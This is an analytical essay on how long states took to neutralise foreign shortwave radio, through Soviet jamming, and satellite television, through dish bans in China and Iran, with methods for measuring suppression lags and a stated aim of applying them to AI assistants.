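# How quickly states neutralized shortwave radio, satellite television, VPNs, Tor and encrypted messaging, and what this predicts for AI assistants

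## What it means to neutralize a technology, and how to time it

Governments that censor news and opinion have repeatedly faced new communication technologies that carry forbidden material past them. Shortwave radio brought foreign broadcasts into the Soviet Union, and satellite television later brought foreign programs into other countries. On the internet, people have used virtual private networks (VPNs, which route a user's traffic through a computer elsewhere), the anonymity network Tor, and messaging apps whose encryption hides a text from everyone but its sender and recipient. Governments have taken countermeasures against each of these. AI assistants such as ChatGPT are the newest of these technologies, and some governments already restrict them.

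People who ask how long a new technology can help users get around state censorship measure different things, so they reach different answers. Some of the disagreement over whether technology favours citizens or censors comes from this.

### Diamond's term and Morozov's objection

In *Liberation Technology*, the Stanford political scientist Larry Diamond (2010) gave optimists a term for any information and communication technology that can "expand political, social, and economic freedom", chiefly meaning the computer, the internet and the mobile phone. His definition is wide enough to include a farmer checking crop prices by phone. A narrower definition works better for questions about censorship: a liberation technology is a communication technology that people expect to weaken a state's control over what its people can learn and say. Shortwave radios and smartphones both fit this definition.

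Diamond's argument was more cautious than his title. He began with Sun Zhigang, a 27-year-old whom police in Guangzhou, China, detained in 2003 for lacking the right papers. Sun died in custody after a beating. A newspaper investigated, websites and chat rooms spread the report, citizens petitioned online, and within months the government announced that it would close more than eight hundred detention centres. But local officials jailed the newspaper's editor, and the authorities closed the website his lawyer had set up about the case. Diamond thought optimists and pessimists could both find support in this. China, Belarus and Iran had acquired tools to filter the internet and identify dissenters, and had shared them. He described a race between democrats and dictatorships, whose outcome would depend on people and organizations, and he reminded enthusiasts that the Victorians had expected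 the telegraph to bring peace.

Evgeny Morozov, a Belarusian writer who had spent about three years training bloggers and activists across the former Soviet Union, made the best-known attack on such hopes. In *The Net Delusion* (2011), the transcript of a Carnegie Council talk on his book of that name, he described governments that paid their own bloggers and mounted cyberattacks on independent publishers. After the Iranian protests of 2009, state news agencies posted the protesters' own photographs with unidentified faces circled in red and asked the public for names.

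Morozov (2011) answered the liberation-technology idea in *Whither Internet Control?*, published in the same journal as Diamond's article. He separated technological control, such as a national filter, from sociopolitical control, such as a law that makes blogging companies responsible for what their users write. Tools that defeat filters do nothing against the law or the police. A government that can no longer censor blogs can still jail bloggers, and Morozov feared that it would jail more of them as the tools got better. In *Texting Like It's 1989*, a chapter of the book, he also objected to comparing internet filters to the Berlin Wall, because engineers can patch a breached firewall within hours and governments can add other kinds of barriers.

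The Times Higher Education reviewer of *The Net Delusion* found Morozov excellent at showing how little Washington knew, but much weaker where he suggested that the internet may be a natural tool for dictators. That seems fair. Morozov accepted that no firewall works all the time, and Diamond accepted that autocrats learn, so they disagreed less than their titles suggest. Deibert and Rohozinski (2010), in *Liberation vs. Control*, thought it misleading to choose between those two labels. Angus (2023), in *How liberating is liberation technology?*, called Diamond's picture of a contest between democrats and autocrats naive because it left out the companies that own the platforms.

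None of these writers tried to measure how long a state needs to neutralize a technology, and their arguments fit one that survives for a year as well as one that survives for thirty.

### Four events, and several answers

A state neutralizes a technology when it reduces the technology's use or effect so far that it no longer troubles the state. This definition is sound, but neutralization is hard to date this way because outsiders seldom know what troubles a government. Four events leave better evidence.

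The first event is a serious countermeasure by the state, such as transmitting noise over a station, outlawing satellite dishes or blocking an app. Speeches against the technology don't count. Use then drops, though not always. In March 2014 Turkey blocked Twitter by tampering with the domain name system, the directory that turns a site's name into a numerical address. Hall, Aaron and colleagues report in *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques*, a reference document from the Internet Research Task Force, that people evaded this so easily that Twitter became more popular, until internet providers blocked its addresses directly. Third, use recovers as people find workarounds and share them. Finally, use stays roughly level for years while both sides keep making small changes.

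The time a state takes to neutralize a technology can depend heavily on the definition used. Suppose, as an invented example, that a foreign messaging app reaches ordinary people in some country and has ten million users after a year, when the government orders internet providers to block it. Three months later, three million people still use it. Workarounds spread, and two years and nine months after the app arrived, it is back to six million users, where it stays until the records end at the ten-year mark.

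| What one times | Answer |
|---|---|
| The first countermeasure | 1 year |
| The first time use is below half its peak | No more than 1 year 3 months |
| Use settling at a level lower than before the block | 2 years 9 months |
| Use falling below half its peak and staying there | Never, in ten years of records |

Nobody involved has made an error. An official reporting to the president would choose the first row, and the workaround's developers would choose the last.

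The first-measure lag is the time from when ordinary people in a country begin using a technology to the state's first serious countermeasure. The suppression lag is the time from the same starting point until use falls below half of its unrestricted or peak level and stays there. Counting from the technology's invention would add years in which the state had nothing to suppress.

The threshold of half is a convention, and changing it can change the lag. With a threshold of three quarters, the same app counts as suppressed soon after the block, because its users never again exceed seven and a half million. A suppression lag therefore means very little unless its threshold is stated. The measure also doesn't work when a state blocks a service before it spreads, because there is no peak to compare with. In that case, only the absolute number of users is useful.

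The app in the example is an unfinished case, so an observer knows only that its suppression lag is longer than ten years. Statisticians call such a case right-censored, a term unrelated to state censorship. A base rate (how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases) has to include unfinished cases, because leaving them out would count only the states' successes and make states look quicker than they are.

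### Use is one quantity and political effect another

Even a perfect count of users would not show how a technology affects politics. In his Carnegie Council talk, Morozov gave the example of East Germany, where people across about 80 percent of the territory could watch Western television and the authorities eventually gave up trying to stop them. Judged by use alone, the state had failed to neutralize the technology. Yet according to Morozov, the East Germans who could not receive Western television were more politically active, protesting more and applying for more exit visas. The viewers' favourite programmes were American soap operas. This comparison is weak evidence that television made viewers less politically active, since the regions may have differed in other ways, but it does count against the assumption that people who follow foreign media will become an opposition.

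A technology could also lose nine tenths of its users and remain a serious nuisance to the state if the remaining tenth includes the journalists and organizers. Morozov observed that blocking limits what most people see, while dissidents keep their own networks for passing material on. Heavy use can also serve the government directly, as it did with the circled photographs in Iran.

Political effect is also far harder to establish than use. Diamond's main example of a widening public debate was Malaysiakini, a Malaysian online newspaper that by July 2008 had about 2.5 million visitors a month, more than any other news site in the country. In March of that year the ruling coalition had lost its two-thirds majority in parliament. Diamond thought online journalism had contributed to this loss, but he conceded that its influence was hard to separate from economic and social change and the government's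 blunders. Use is the better quantity to time because it can be counted, and a claim about political effect needs its own evidence.

### Where a state can act

A state that wants people to use a technology less can act on the sender, the signal or network, the device, the user, or the supply of alternatives. Most censoring states use several of these approaches at once.

The sender is the broadcaster, publisher or company at the far end. A government can prosecute it, threaten its licence or make it remove material. China, for instance, licenses search engines only if they keep lists of forbidden terms. A government can also attack the sender with a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers flood a website with artificial traffic until it fails. Morozov pointed out that such an attack removes the material everywhere, while a national filter removes it in one country, and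 that investigators struggle to trace who ordered the attack. Legal pressure works less well on a sender abroad with no staff, customers or income in the country.

To act on a radio signal, a state transmits noise on the same frequency. To act on internet traffic, it works through the providers and international gateways that carry the country's data. Data travel in packets, each beginning with a header that gives the sender's and destination's addresses. The simplest filter reads the header and discards packets going to a listed address. This takes little computing power and is hard to evade without routing traffic through another computer, but it is crude, because unrelated sites can share an address and a large service may use thousands of them.

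Deep packet inspection examines the contents of packets as well as their headers. Equipment at the provider copies the passing traffic, so that inspection does not delay the original, and puts the packets of each exchange back in order. It then searches them for forbidden words or for the characteristic pattern of a forbidden program. When it finds a match, the system can break the connection, for example by injecting a forged message that makes the two computers end it. Encryption hides the words, but the opening message of a secure web connection often still names the site in readable text, and the sizes and timing of packets differ between a video and a page of text. The censor can therefore often identify a service without reading what its users say.

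Hall and colleagues rate this the most powerful way of identifying traffic and also one of the most expensive. It can also lead a censor to block harmless traffic. When a newer technique concealed the name of the site, China in 2020 began to cut every connection that used it. Collateral damage is the harm a block does to things the state wants to keep working, and a censor can bear it more easily while few people or businesses depend on what the block breaks.

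A government may also slow a service down without blocking it. This is a form of friction, which makes information slower, more expensive or more awkward to reach, but not impossible. In Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored*, the political scientist Margaret Roberts compares friction to a tax. People who badly want the information put up with it, and most people don't bother. Friction is one reason a government can be satisfied even when the number of users settles well above zero.

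A state can target the device by banning the receiver or dictating what software it runs. China once wanted a program called Green Dam on every computer; Morozov says it mistook photographs with too much pink in them for pornography. Hall and colleagues consider compulsory software hard to impose at scale and easy to get around, unless it comes preinstalled and the owner cannot easily change it.

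States use surveillance, fines and prison against users, and they do not need to catch everyone. *Digital Control* (Lenz, Volpert and colleagues, 2026) cites a proverb that sums up Vietnam's practice, "kill one to warn one hundred", meaning that a few prominent arrests lead everyone else to censor themselves.

The remaining point of action is to supply a state-backed substitute, a domestic service that the government can control and promotes in place of a foreign one. Iran banned Gmail in February 2010 and announced a national e-mail system. Morozov's explanation is that a government can easily make a domestic company delete posts or go offline on the day of a protest, while the same demand to an American company causes an international row. A substitute also reduces what people lose when the foreign service disappears, so fewer have a reason to look for a workaround.

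Lenz and colleagues compared twenty countries, five drawn at random from each of four groups that ranged from free to unfree or unrated. Democracies relied mainly on law, states in the middle combined filtering with propaganda, and the most restrictive states denied physical access. These samples are small, but their finding that control often shifts from one method to another matters for timing, because a government that lifts a block may have given up or may have started arresting people.

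### What it takes to reach an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a conversational program built on a large language model. The model is trained on enormous amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of the text it receives, and developers train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. Unlike a radio station, which sends every listener the same programme, an assistant writes an answer to each person's question.

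ChatGPT and similar services run their models on the supplier's computers, not on the user's device. The user must therefore reach those computers over the internet, and a state can block that connection as it blocks any website. Regular use generally also requires an account, which the supplier can suspend, and the fuller versions require a form of payment the supplier accepts.

The supplier also has to be willing to serve the country. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a list of the places it supports. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, anyone who uses the service from elsewhere risks losing their account, and the company blocks customers whose payment method is from outside the list. Customers who signed up in a supported country may have trouble logging in while travelling in an unsupported one. OpenAI publishes no list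 of excluded countries for its API, which lets other companies' programs use its models, but the API is unavailable anywhere missing from the supported list.

Supplier exclusion is a company's own refusal to serve users in a country, whatever that country's government does. It doesn't affect open-weight models once people have downloaded the trained parameters, which they can run on their own computers. It makes the neutralization of hosted assistants harder to time, because low use in a country may reflect the company's exclusion, the government's block or both, and only the government's block can end a first-measure lag.

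## Shortwave radio: forty years of Soviet jamming

Shortwave radio has the longest history of state countermeasures of the five technologies. Between 1948 and 1988 the Soviet Union transmitted noise over foreign stations that broadcast in the languages of its people. Its main targets were Voice of America (the US government's foreign broadcaster), the BBC, West Germany's Deutsche Welle, and Radio Liberty, a Munich station that the CIA had set up to give Soviet listeners uncensored news of their own country. Radio Free Europe did the same for Eastern Europe.

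### How shortwave arrives, and how noise covers it

In daytime, a medium-wave (AM) signal travels along the earth's surface and fades after about a hundred miles, so it could not cover the Soviet Union from abroad. A shortwave transmitter sends its signal upward at a slant, and the ionosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere that sunlight fills with charged particles, bends it back to the ground far away. People at the landing point hear the station clearly, while people much nearer the transmitter may hear nothing. The Hoover Institution's *Cold War Broadcasting Impact*, a report on a 2004 conference, describes a transmitter on Spain's Costa Brava whose signal reached Moscow by reflecting off the ionosphere above Wrocław, Poland. The landing point moves with the frequency and with the state of the ionosphere, which changes between day and night.

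A jammer sends noise on the same frequency as a broadcast. A radio reproduces whatever arrives on the frequency it is tuned to, so the listener hears both. Whether the jamming works depends on which signal is stronger at the listener's radio. *Russian Jamming* (Popular Electronics, 1959) pointed out that a jammer weaker than the broadcast does more harm than good, because it only advertises the station the government wants to hide.

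Rimantas Pleikys, a former Lithuanian communications minister, described two kinds of jammer in *Radio Jamming in the Soviet Union* (2006). Long-range jammers, of 50 to 500 kilowatts each, stood 500 to 3,000 kilometres from their target region and bounced their noise off the ionosphere. Their noise was therefore as unreliable as the broadcast, and because the two came from different directions, they did not always reach the same places. Local jammers, of only 1 to 20 kilowatts each, were grouped ten to twenty to a site and covered a city by ground wave. Their noise was steady but carried only about 30 kilometres.

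This is why listening was harder in cities than in villages. Jamming the countryside equally well would have taken a local site roughly every fifty kilometres across the largest country on earth. In September 1986 Ligachev and Chebrikov, two members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, counted 13 long-range centres, which jammed about 30 percent of Soviet territory, and local jammers in 81 cities (*Memorandum to Central Committee from Politburo Members Ligachev and Chebrikov on Jamming*, 1986). Together these covered, "with varying effectiveness", regions where 100 to 130 million of the country's roughly 280 million people lived.

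In 1982 Soviet Ukraine's communications minister told the republic's party leadership that only nine cities had local jammers and that 16 of the 25 provinces had no equipment at all. He had 307 transmitters and thought he needed three times as many. His report, reproduced in the Lviv Center's *Ministry of Communications of the Ukrainian SSR on Jamming Foreign Radio Stations*, lists Voice of America on 151 frequencies and the BBC on 78.

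At listening posts a few kilometres from each jamming site, operators, most of them women, scanned the dial and telephoned the transmitter crew with the frequencies to cover. The jammers covered Radio Liberty with an electronic roar. When they resumed jamming Voice of America, the BBC and Deutsche Welle in August 1968, after a five-year pause, they used a distorted version of Mayak, a Soviet music and news station. From 1976 they also used a tape that mixed a male and a female announcer into something resembling speech. According to Pleikys, the transmitters also disturbed Soviet television and radio reception, and the noise got into tape recorders and record players.

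### How broadcasters and listeners got around it

Broadcasters could increase power, add transmitters and send the same programme on many frequencies at once, so that the jammers had to cover all of them. They could also broadcast right beside a Soviet station's frequency, where jamming would spoil the Soviet programme too. They repeated programmes and used short, repetitive sentences so that a listener who lost half a bulletin could still follow it. After China and the Soviet Union fell out, Radio Beijing sometimes played its Russian programmes backwards. The jammers left those frequencies alone, and Soviet monitors had to tape the programmes and reverse them to learn what they contained.

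Broadcasters could also avoid some jamming at dusk. The ionosphere reflects higher frequencies in daylight than after dark, and night reaches the east first. For a while each evening, a long-range jammer a few thousand kilometres east of its target was already in darkness, so its noise on a high frequency escaped into space. The broadcaster to the west still had a sunlit path and could use that same frequency. Engineers called this twilight immunity.

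Listeners found ways around the jamming. Most Soviet sets could not receive the shorter wavelengths, where reception was often better, so people had their radios altered. In *Measures to Vigorously Counteract Hostile Radio Propaganda Directed at the Soviet Population* (1960), the Communist Party's propaganda department complained that disabled veterans and radio amateurs did this for 250 rubles, and that men approached customers buying radios in GUM, the Moscow department store. The department estimated that up to 20 million sets could receive foreign stations. City people also listened at their dachas, the country cottages where many spent weekends, because local jamming did not reach that far. In town, some found that being under a bridge or inside a steel-framed building weakened the jamming signal more than the broadcast.

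In April 1959, eleven years after jamming began, the KGB checked reception in 13 large cities, their suburbs and some 20 other towns. According to its report *On the State of Jamming anti-Soviet Radio Programs of Foreign Radio Stations* (1959), Voice of America was audible in most of these places because the jamming was poor. The same report recorded that the BBC came through on eleven frequencies one morning in the suburbs of Kiev.

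### Forty years, with pauses

Voice of America first broadcast in Russian on 17 February 1947. The Soviet Union began jamming it on 3 February 1948 and the BBC on 13 April (Parta 2007, *Trends in Listening to Western Broadcasters in the USSR*). The lag between Voice of America's first Russian broadcast and the first jamming was just under a year.

Some historians give later starting dates, probably because the first jamming was modest. According to *British surveillance of postwar Soviet radio jamming* (2024), which draws on logs from a BBC receiving station south of London, the jamming escalated sharply in April 1949. The CIA's *Political and Security Implications of Jamming by USSR of BOA/BBC Broadcasts* (1949) also dates the start of full-scale jamming to late April 1949. CIA analysts thought the Soviet government had practised jamming in the Far East for over a year and now wanted to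 hide the success of the Berlin airlift from its people. If April 1949 is taken as the start, the lag is a little over two years.

The Soviet Union already had a jamming network when Radio Liberty went on the air on 1 March 1953, and it jammed the station without a break from that month until November 1988. Parta says the jamming began on the station's first day, while Pleikys gives 23 March. Soviet jamming of other stations varied with diplomacy.

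| Period | Voice of America and BBC in Russian | Radio Liberty |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 to June 1963 | Jammed, with short or partial pauses in 1956 and 1959–60 | Jammed from March 1953 |
| June 1963 to August 1968 | Clear | Jammed |
| August 1968 to September 1973 | Jammed | Jammed |
| September 1973 to August 1980 | Clear | Jammed |
| August 1980 to early 1987 | Jammed | Jammed |
| 1987 to November 1988 | Clear | Jammed |

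The first long pause in jamming followed the Cuban missile crisis, when Washington and Moscow were negotiating a nuclear test ban, and lasted until the invasion of Czechoslovakia ended it. The second followed the détente of the early 1970s and lasted until unrest in Poland ended it. In all, Voice of America was free of jamming for about twelve of the thirty-nine years.

During the partial pause of 1959–60, after Khrushchev's visit to the United States, Soviet operators jammed only the items that officials considered slanderous. According to the propaganda department's count, they at first jammed 3 to 5 percent of Voice of America's output. The share rose to 25 to 30 percent in March and April 1960, and to 75 to 95 percent in May, the month the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

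Jamming resumed on 20 August 1980 and ended on the night of 21 to 22 November 1988, though sources disagree on both dates. Parta places the resumption in 1981, when Poland declared martial law, but elsewhere in the same chapter gives August 1980. The earlier date is right. *Russian jamming fails to block radio* (1980), a report from Moscow published in the New Zealand newspaper The Press on 6 September 1980, said the jamming had begun on 20 August, during the Polish strikes, and was in its third week. Pleikys dates the end of jamming to 29 November 1988. But according to the Hoover Institution's report, George Woodard, an engineer with the American stations, got a call at his home in Munich on the night of 21 November from operators who had noticed that the jamming had stopped. This is better evidence because it comes from the receiving end. It also fits Parta's date of 22 November, since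 a late-night call in Munich would have been after midnight in Moscow.

### Counting listeners from outside

Nobody could poll people in the Soviet Union about foreign radio and publish the results, so the broadcasters interviewed Soviet citizens who travelled abroad. Radio Liberty's research unit, directed for many years by R. Eugene Parta, collected more than 50,000 interviews between 1972 and 1990.

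Many travellers were wary of foreigners with questionnaires, so in the 1970s, according to Parta's *SAAOR Survey Methodology* (2007), interviewers brought up radio in a general conversation about the media and filled in the form afterwards. The interviewers worked for independent survey institutes and did not know that any particular station had a special interest in the survey. By the mid-1980s travellers had relaxed enough for interviewers to bring out the form.

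These travellers were not typical. The authorities had screened them for loyalty, about a quarter belonged to the Communist Party against 9 percent of adults, and few were old, rural or poorly educated. To correct for this, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a model of the Soviet population, which Parta outlines in *The MIT Mass Media Computer Simulation Methodology* (2007). It split adults into 480 groups by age (three bands), education (two levels), sex, town or country, Party membership and region (ten of them). The audience estimate is the sum, over all groups, of the number of people in the group multiplied by the share of them who listen:

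audience = Σ (people in group × listening rate in group)

Census and Party data supplied the first factor. The second was harder to estimate because many groups had few interviews or none. The team had reliable rates for broad categories, such as all men or all city dwellers, and used an algorithm by the Harvard statistician Frederick Mosteller to estimate small-group rates consistent with the broad ones. This is reasonable if traits combine in a regular way, but it cannot show that, say, elderly village women in Central Asia behaved differently from that pattern if almost none of them travelled.

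Ordinary margins of error do not apply to such an estimate, so the team calculated how much each group's figure would change if a single respondent had been misclassified. The figures for large groups with few travellers changed a lot. Fortunately, the sample was largest among educated city men, who also listened most.

Between 1978 and 1990, Western stations together reached a stable audience of around 25 percent of Soviet adults in an average week, which in 1989 meant more than 50 million people. Jamming affected how people listened more than how many listened. In a study from the early 1980s, 51 percent of the listeners questioned said they tuned in less often than before August 1980, and listeners also stayed for shorter periods. Yet by 1984 the weekly audience was back at its 1980 level. Roberts's comparison of friction to a tax fits this pattern well, since most listeners kept tuning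 in but listened less.

The closest thing to an experiment on jamming is the change in Radio Liberty's audience after it stopped. The station reached 10 percent of adults a week in 1988, under the heaviest jamming, and 16.8 percent in the second half of 1989, without any. The political drama of 1989 may also have contributed to the increase. Most of the new listeners came from other Western stations, so the total audience grew only slightly. Jamming Radio Liberty had partly moved people to the BBC and Voice of America.

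The measured weekly audience for Western radio as a whole never came close to halving. The worst year was 1986, when it fell to 18.9 percent from 25.6 percent the year before. Radio Liberty alone is a closer call. Half of its 1989 level would be 8.4 percent, and Parta's estimates for the late 1970s, which he trusts less, run from 4 to 7 percent. By that measure the Soviet Union had pushed the station below the threshold, but the audience climbed to about 10 percent by 1985 despite continued jamming. No comparable figures exist for the 1950s and 1960s. Listening may well have been lower then, but it did not stay low, as a suppression lag requires. Shortwave in the Soviet Union is therefore an unfinished case, with a suppression lag of at least forty years.

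Parta's audience estimates may be biased, because his unit worked for a broadcaster whose budget depended on having an audience. In *Under the Radar* (2022), he recounts that the unit's data helped Radio Liberty survive attacks in Congress. The best check on his estimates is a Soviet survey from around 1980, in which the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Sociology found that 27 percent of 6,365 people in six cities listened to Western radio weekly. As Parta notes in *Comparison of SAAOR Findings with Data from the Archives of the Institute* (2007), this is very close to his own estimates of about 25 percent for 1980 and 1981.

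The two figures match slightly less well than they appear to, because the Soviet survey covered only city people, who listened more than villagers did, while Parta's figure is for the whole country. His urban figure would have been higher than the Soviet one. The gap could mean that his method overcounted listeners, or that people were reluctant to admit to a Soviet interviewer that they listened to what officials called enemy voices. The reasons people gave for listening also differed. In the Soviet survey, 69 percent mentioned music and entertainment, compared with about 20 percent of Parta's travellers, probably because young people seldom got permission to travel.

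Surveys inside the country in 1990 found that 30 and 33 percent had heard Western radio in the past year, which is also close to Parta's 29 percent. In *Data Validation* (2007), Parta calls such agreement compelling evidence but "not scientific proof". That seems right. An audience of a fifth to a quarter of adults is well supported, but small year-to-year changes are not.

Even an accurate audience figure would leave out people who valued a station they could not hear. A man in Kazan told Mark Pomar, who had worked at the American stations, that jamming had kept him from ever hearing Radio Liberty's Tatar service. He valued it anyway, because its existence showed that somebody in the West knew about his people.

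### Did jamming cost more than broadcasting?

Nearly every account includes the claim that the Soviet Union spent more on jamming than the West spent on programmes. Parta cites one page of Michael Nelson's 1997 history *War of the Black Heavens* for it. The AIB (2020), a trade association of international broadcasters, more cautiously calls it a theory.

Published estimates of the cost of jamming vary widely. In 1959 Popular Electronics reported that the Polish government, after it stopped jamming, had admitted to spending over a hundred dollars for every dollar that Voice of America spent on its Polish programmes. The magazine estimated the whole communist effort at more than $100 million. In 1980 the BBC put the Soviet cost at $425,000 a day, or about $155 million a year. In 1987 the Los Angeles Times editorial *Jamming Elsewhere* cited unnamed "British experts" for a figure of $1.2 billion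 a year, more than all Western governments spent on the broadcasts. The Heritage Foundation's *Losing the War of Ideas in Eastern Europe* gave a range of $750 million to $1.2 billion while arguing that Congress should spend more on the stations.

The estimated cost of jamming grew roughly fivefold to eightfold within seven years, although the network did not. Apart from the Polish government, everyone who supplied a figure was on the broadcasters' side, and they saw a high cost to Moscow as proof of their own importance.

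Ligachev and Chebrikov put the network's total power at about 40,000 kilowatts. If every transmitter had run day and night, the network would have emitted about 350 million kilowatt-hours a year. Assuming that transmitters drew twice the power they emitted and that electricity cost five US cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would have cost roughly $35 million a year. The rest of a billion dollars would have to be staff, equipment and construction. That is possible, but it has to be taken on trust, because the Los Angeles Times gave no breakdown and the Politburo members wrote only of "considerable material resources".

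Jamming probably cost more than broadcasting, but nobody has shown by how much. One shortwave transmitter can reach many cities, and each of those cities needs its own jammers. The Hoover Institution's report gives a figure of about 3,000 jamming transmitters against some 150 Western ones. Pleikys reports that at least 1,600 jammers shut down across the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria at the end of 1988. Most jammers were much smaller than the transmitters they opposed, so these counts don't give the ratio of costs.

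### Why the jamming stopped

Ligachev and Chebrikov conceded that jamming the whole country well was technically difficult and expensive. They recommended ending the jamming of Voice of America, the BBC, Radio Beijing and Radio Korea and using the freed equipment to jam Radio Liberty, Radio Free Europe, Deutsche Welle and the Voice of Israel better. They based this choice on content, judging that Voice of America and the BBC were slanted but at least tried to appear impartial, while the stations still to be jammed were openly hostile.

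The Soviet Union followed this plan at first. In January 1987 it stopped jamming the BBC and used the equipment against Deutsche Welle and Radio Liberty instead. In May it stopped jamming Voice of America and promptly assigned two transmitters to jam Radio Liberty and Radio Free Europe. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets to Continue Jamming 2 Stations* that a Foreign Ministry spokesman called the May decision "an act of good will" and credited glasnost, Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of greater openness. Contrary to the memorandum, the Soviet Union also stopped jamming Deutsche Welle that month. It continued jamming Radio Liberty for another eighteen months.

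The Soviet government stopped jamming because it wanted a different relationship with its own public and with the West, as it had for a time in 1963 and 1973. According to the Hoover Institution, Gorbachev had come to see jamming as futile, especially when his reforms needed openness. Cost and incomplete coverage surely made the decision easier. But the jammers worked about as well in 1988 as they had in 1980, and Radio Liberty's audience jumped as soon as jamming stopped, so it had still been keeping listeners away.

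Parta suggests another motive. If secret Soviet polls showed the same fall in listening in 1986 as his own did, officials may have judged that they could safely stop jamming. Listening fell while the jamming was at full strength, and Parta connects the fall with Soviet media becoming livelier and less censored. Soviet television began a breakfast show and a less formal late-night news programme around this time. Competition from domestic media thus took more listeners from Western radio in one year than the renewed jamming had in the four years after 1980. The audience recovered once the jamming ended and politics became more heated.

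### Since 1988

Other governments have continued to jam shortwave. Iraq jammed the BBC during the 1991 Gulf War, and AIB reported in 2020 that North Korea had more recently jammed Radio Free Asia, a US-funded station. As audiences left shortwave, some states began jamming satellites instead.

Since then, shortwave services have lost more to broadcasters' own cuts than to jamming. Voice of America ended its Russian-language radio broadcasts on 26 July 2008, according to *U.S. Jamming Its Own Radio Broadcasts In A Crisis With Russia* (2008), an article on the campaigning website FreeMediaOnline that attacked the decision. Russia went to war with Georgia thirteen days later.

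A much larger withdrawal began in 2025. On 14 March President Donald Trump ordered the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and funds Radio Free Asia and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (two stations that merged in 1976), to shrink to the minimum the law requires. The next day the agency put more than 1,300 Voice of America staff on leave, and it moved to cancel the other stations' grants. Lawsuits followed, and in April a federal judge ordered the agency to restore Voice of America's programming, but at the end of October Radio Free Asia suspended its news production for lack of money. Its listeners in North Korea lost its news, as the jammers had intended, without Pyongyang doing anything. AI companies can have the same effect when they refuse to serve a country.

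## Satellite television: banned dishes and rival channels

Satellite television reached ordinary homes in Asia and the Middle East in the early 1990s, soon after the Soviet Union gave up jamming shortwave. A broadcaster beams its channel up to a satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, which circles the earth once a day and so appears fixed from the ground. The satellite sends the signal back down over an area that can span a continent. Anyone there who points a dish at the satellite can receive every unscrambled channel it carries.

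A government can filter cable television because a cable company receives the satellite channels and chooses which ones to pass on to viewers, so one order can remove a channel from thousands of homes. A private dish receives channels directly from the satellite, and its signal does not cross a national gateway as internet traffic does. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body, writes in *Xinhua article questions lack of enforcement of satellite reception* that China bans private dishes because the authorities cannot block the signals.

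### Outlawing the dish

Star TV, a Hong Kong network whose five channels included BBC news and MTV, began broadcasting across Asia in 1991. China restricted dishes that same year, according to The Independent, but most owners installed them without applying for permission. On 5 October 1993 China's State Council published a much tougher decree, the *Rules for the Administration of Ground-Based Reception Equipment for Satellite Television Broadcasts*. If the decree counts as the first serious countermeasure, it came about two years after Star TV began broadcasting.

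Officials had counted 40,000 dishes, which The Independent thought far too few. Patrick Tyler of the New York Times put the number at about 500,000, in a report copied into the mailing-list post *Multi-Media, China Style* (Hughes, 1993). He also reported that Star reached 4.8 million Chinese households, so most of them must have shared a dish by cable. The decree carried fines of roughly $900 to $9,000, but six weeks after its publication the police had not removed any dishes. Staff at a Beijing shop told a caller that they no longer sold dishes, then offered the same person one at the counter for $650.

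The State Council adopted the rules on 20 August 1993, before Rupert Murdoch gave the speech that many accounts blame for the ban. Murdoch, who had bought control of Star in July, declared at the beginning of September that satellite television threatened totalitarian regimes everywhere. His speech may have made the government more determined to enforce the rules.

Iran moved at about the same speed. A few rich families had dishes from 1990, and others passed round videotapes of Turkish channels, according to Khiabani (2015), in *Satellite TV in Iran and the western cultural assault*. Dishes went on general sale in about 1993. In June 1994, the authorities seized 1,965 of them on the road from the port of Bandar Abbas, according to The Independent's *Tehran homes in on satellite dishes* (1994). Parliament then banned the import, manufacture, distribution and use of dishes, with effect from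 April 1995. Sources date this law to 1994 or 1995, probably because the Iranian year in which it passed ran from March to March. The first large seizure came about one year after dishes went on general sale, and the ban took effect about two years after.

By then Tehran alone had an estimated 400,000 dishes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Fighting Back Against Invasion of Satellite Dishes* (1995). The government threatened to search for them by helicopter. One family moved its dishes into the courtyard and covered them with white gauze, and others ordered dishes small enough to use through a window.

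### How many Iranians kept watching

Iran's police never kept up with sales of banned satellite dishes. In December 2002 a member of parliament, Ali Asghar Amir Sherdoust, said that Iranians had bought three million dishes and receivers since the ban and that the police had seized 70,000, or about 2 percent. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that parliament voted that day to replace the ban with a law allowing receivers limited to approved channels. The bill still needed the consent of the Guardians Council, a conservative body that can veto legislation, and the ban remained law.

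Enforcement in Iran depended on who was president. Khiabani describes strict enforcement under Rafsanjani, a rule under Khatami that police needed a judge's warrant to search a home, and a return to raids under Ahmadinejad, usually for political reasons. In about 2015 an opinion piece in The New Arab, *Watching satellite TV in Tehran*, said the raids had ended after 21 years. In July 2016 the authorities destroyed 100,000 dishes (The Christian Science Monitor, *Why did Iran destroy 100,000 satellite dishes?*). The BBC's *Iran media guide* says around 70 percent of households have a dish. Iran had about 24 million households at the time, so the authorities destroyed less than 1 percent of the dishes in use.

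Many of the audience figures come from Iranian officials, who had good reason to understate them. *Satellite Wars* (Tehran Bureau, 2012) reports that the state broadcaster's deputy chief said as many as 40 percent of Iranians watched forbidden channels, and that a state media poll found half the population owned dishes. It also gives an American estimate that 32 percent watched in an average week. In December 2013 the culture minister, Ali Jannati, said that more than 70 percent of people in Tehran watched banned channels (Niayesh, *Iranian Minister*, 2013). Jannati wanted to relax the law, so a high number suited him better than it suited the broadcaster.

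These figures measure different things (owning a dish, ever watching, watching weekly), and some of the early ones are unreliable. *Iran DTH TV heading for 100%* (Forrester, 2014) repeats an Iranian newspaper's claim that ownership rose from barely 1 percent of homes in 1995 to about 71 percent. The starting figure is too low if Tehran really had 400,000 dishes, because that would already be about 3 percent of the country's households. Still, satellite viewing in Iran clearly grew many times over after the state banned it.

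In a 2021 online survey of 27,000 literate Iranian adults by GAMAAN, a Dutch-based group, 55 percent said they watched foreign-based satellite channels daily or weekly, Iran Times reported. Such a survey probably attracts too many of the government's critics, though GAMAAN weights its results to correct for this. Even if the true share were considerably lower, the audience would still be tens of millions.

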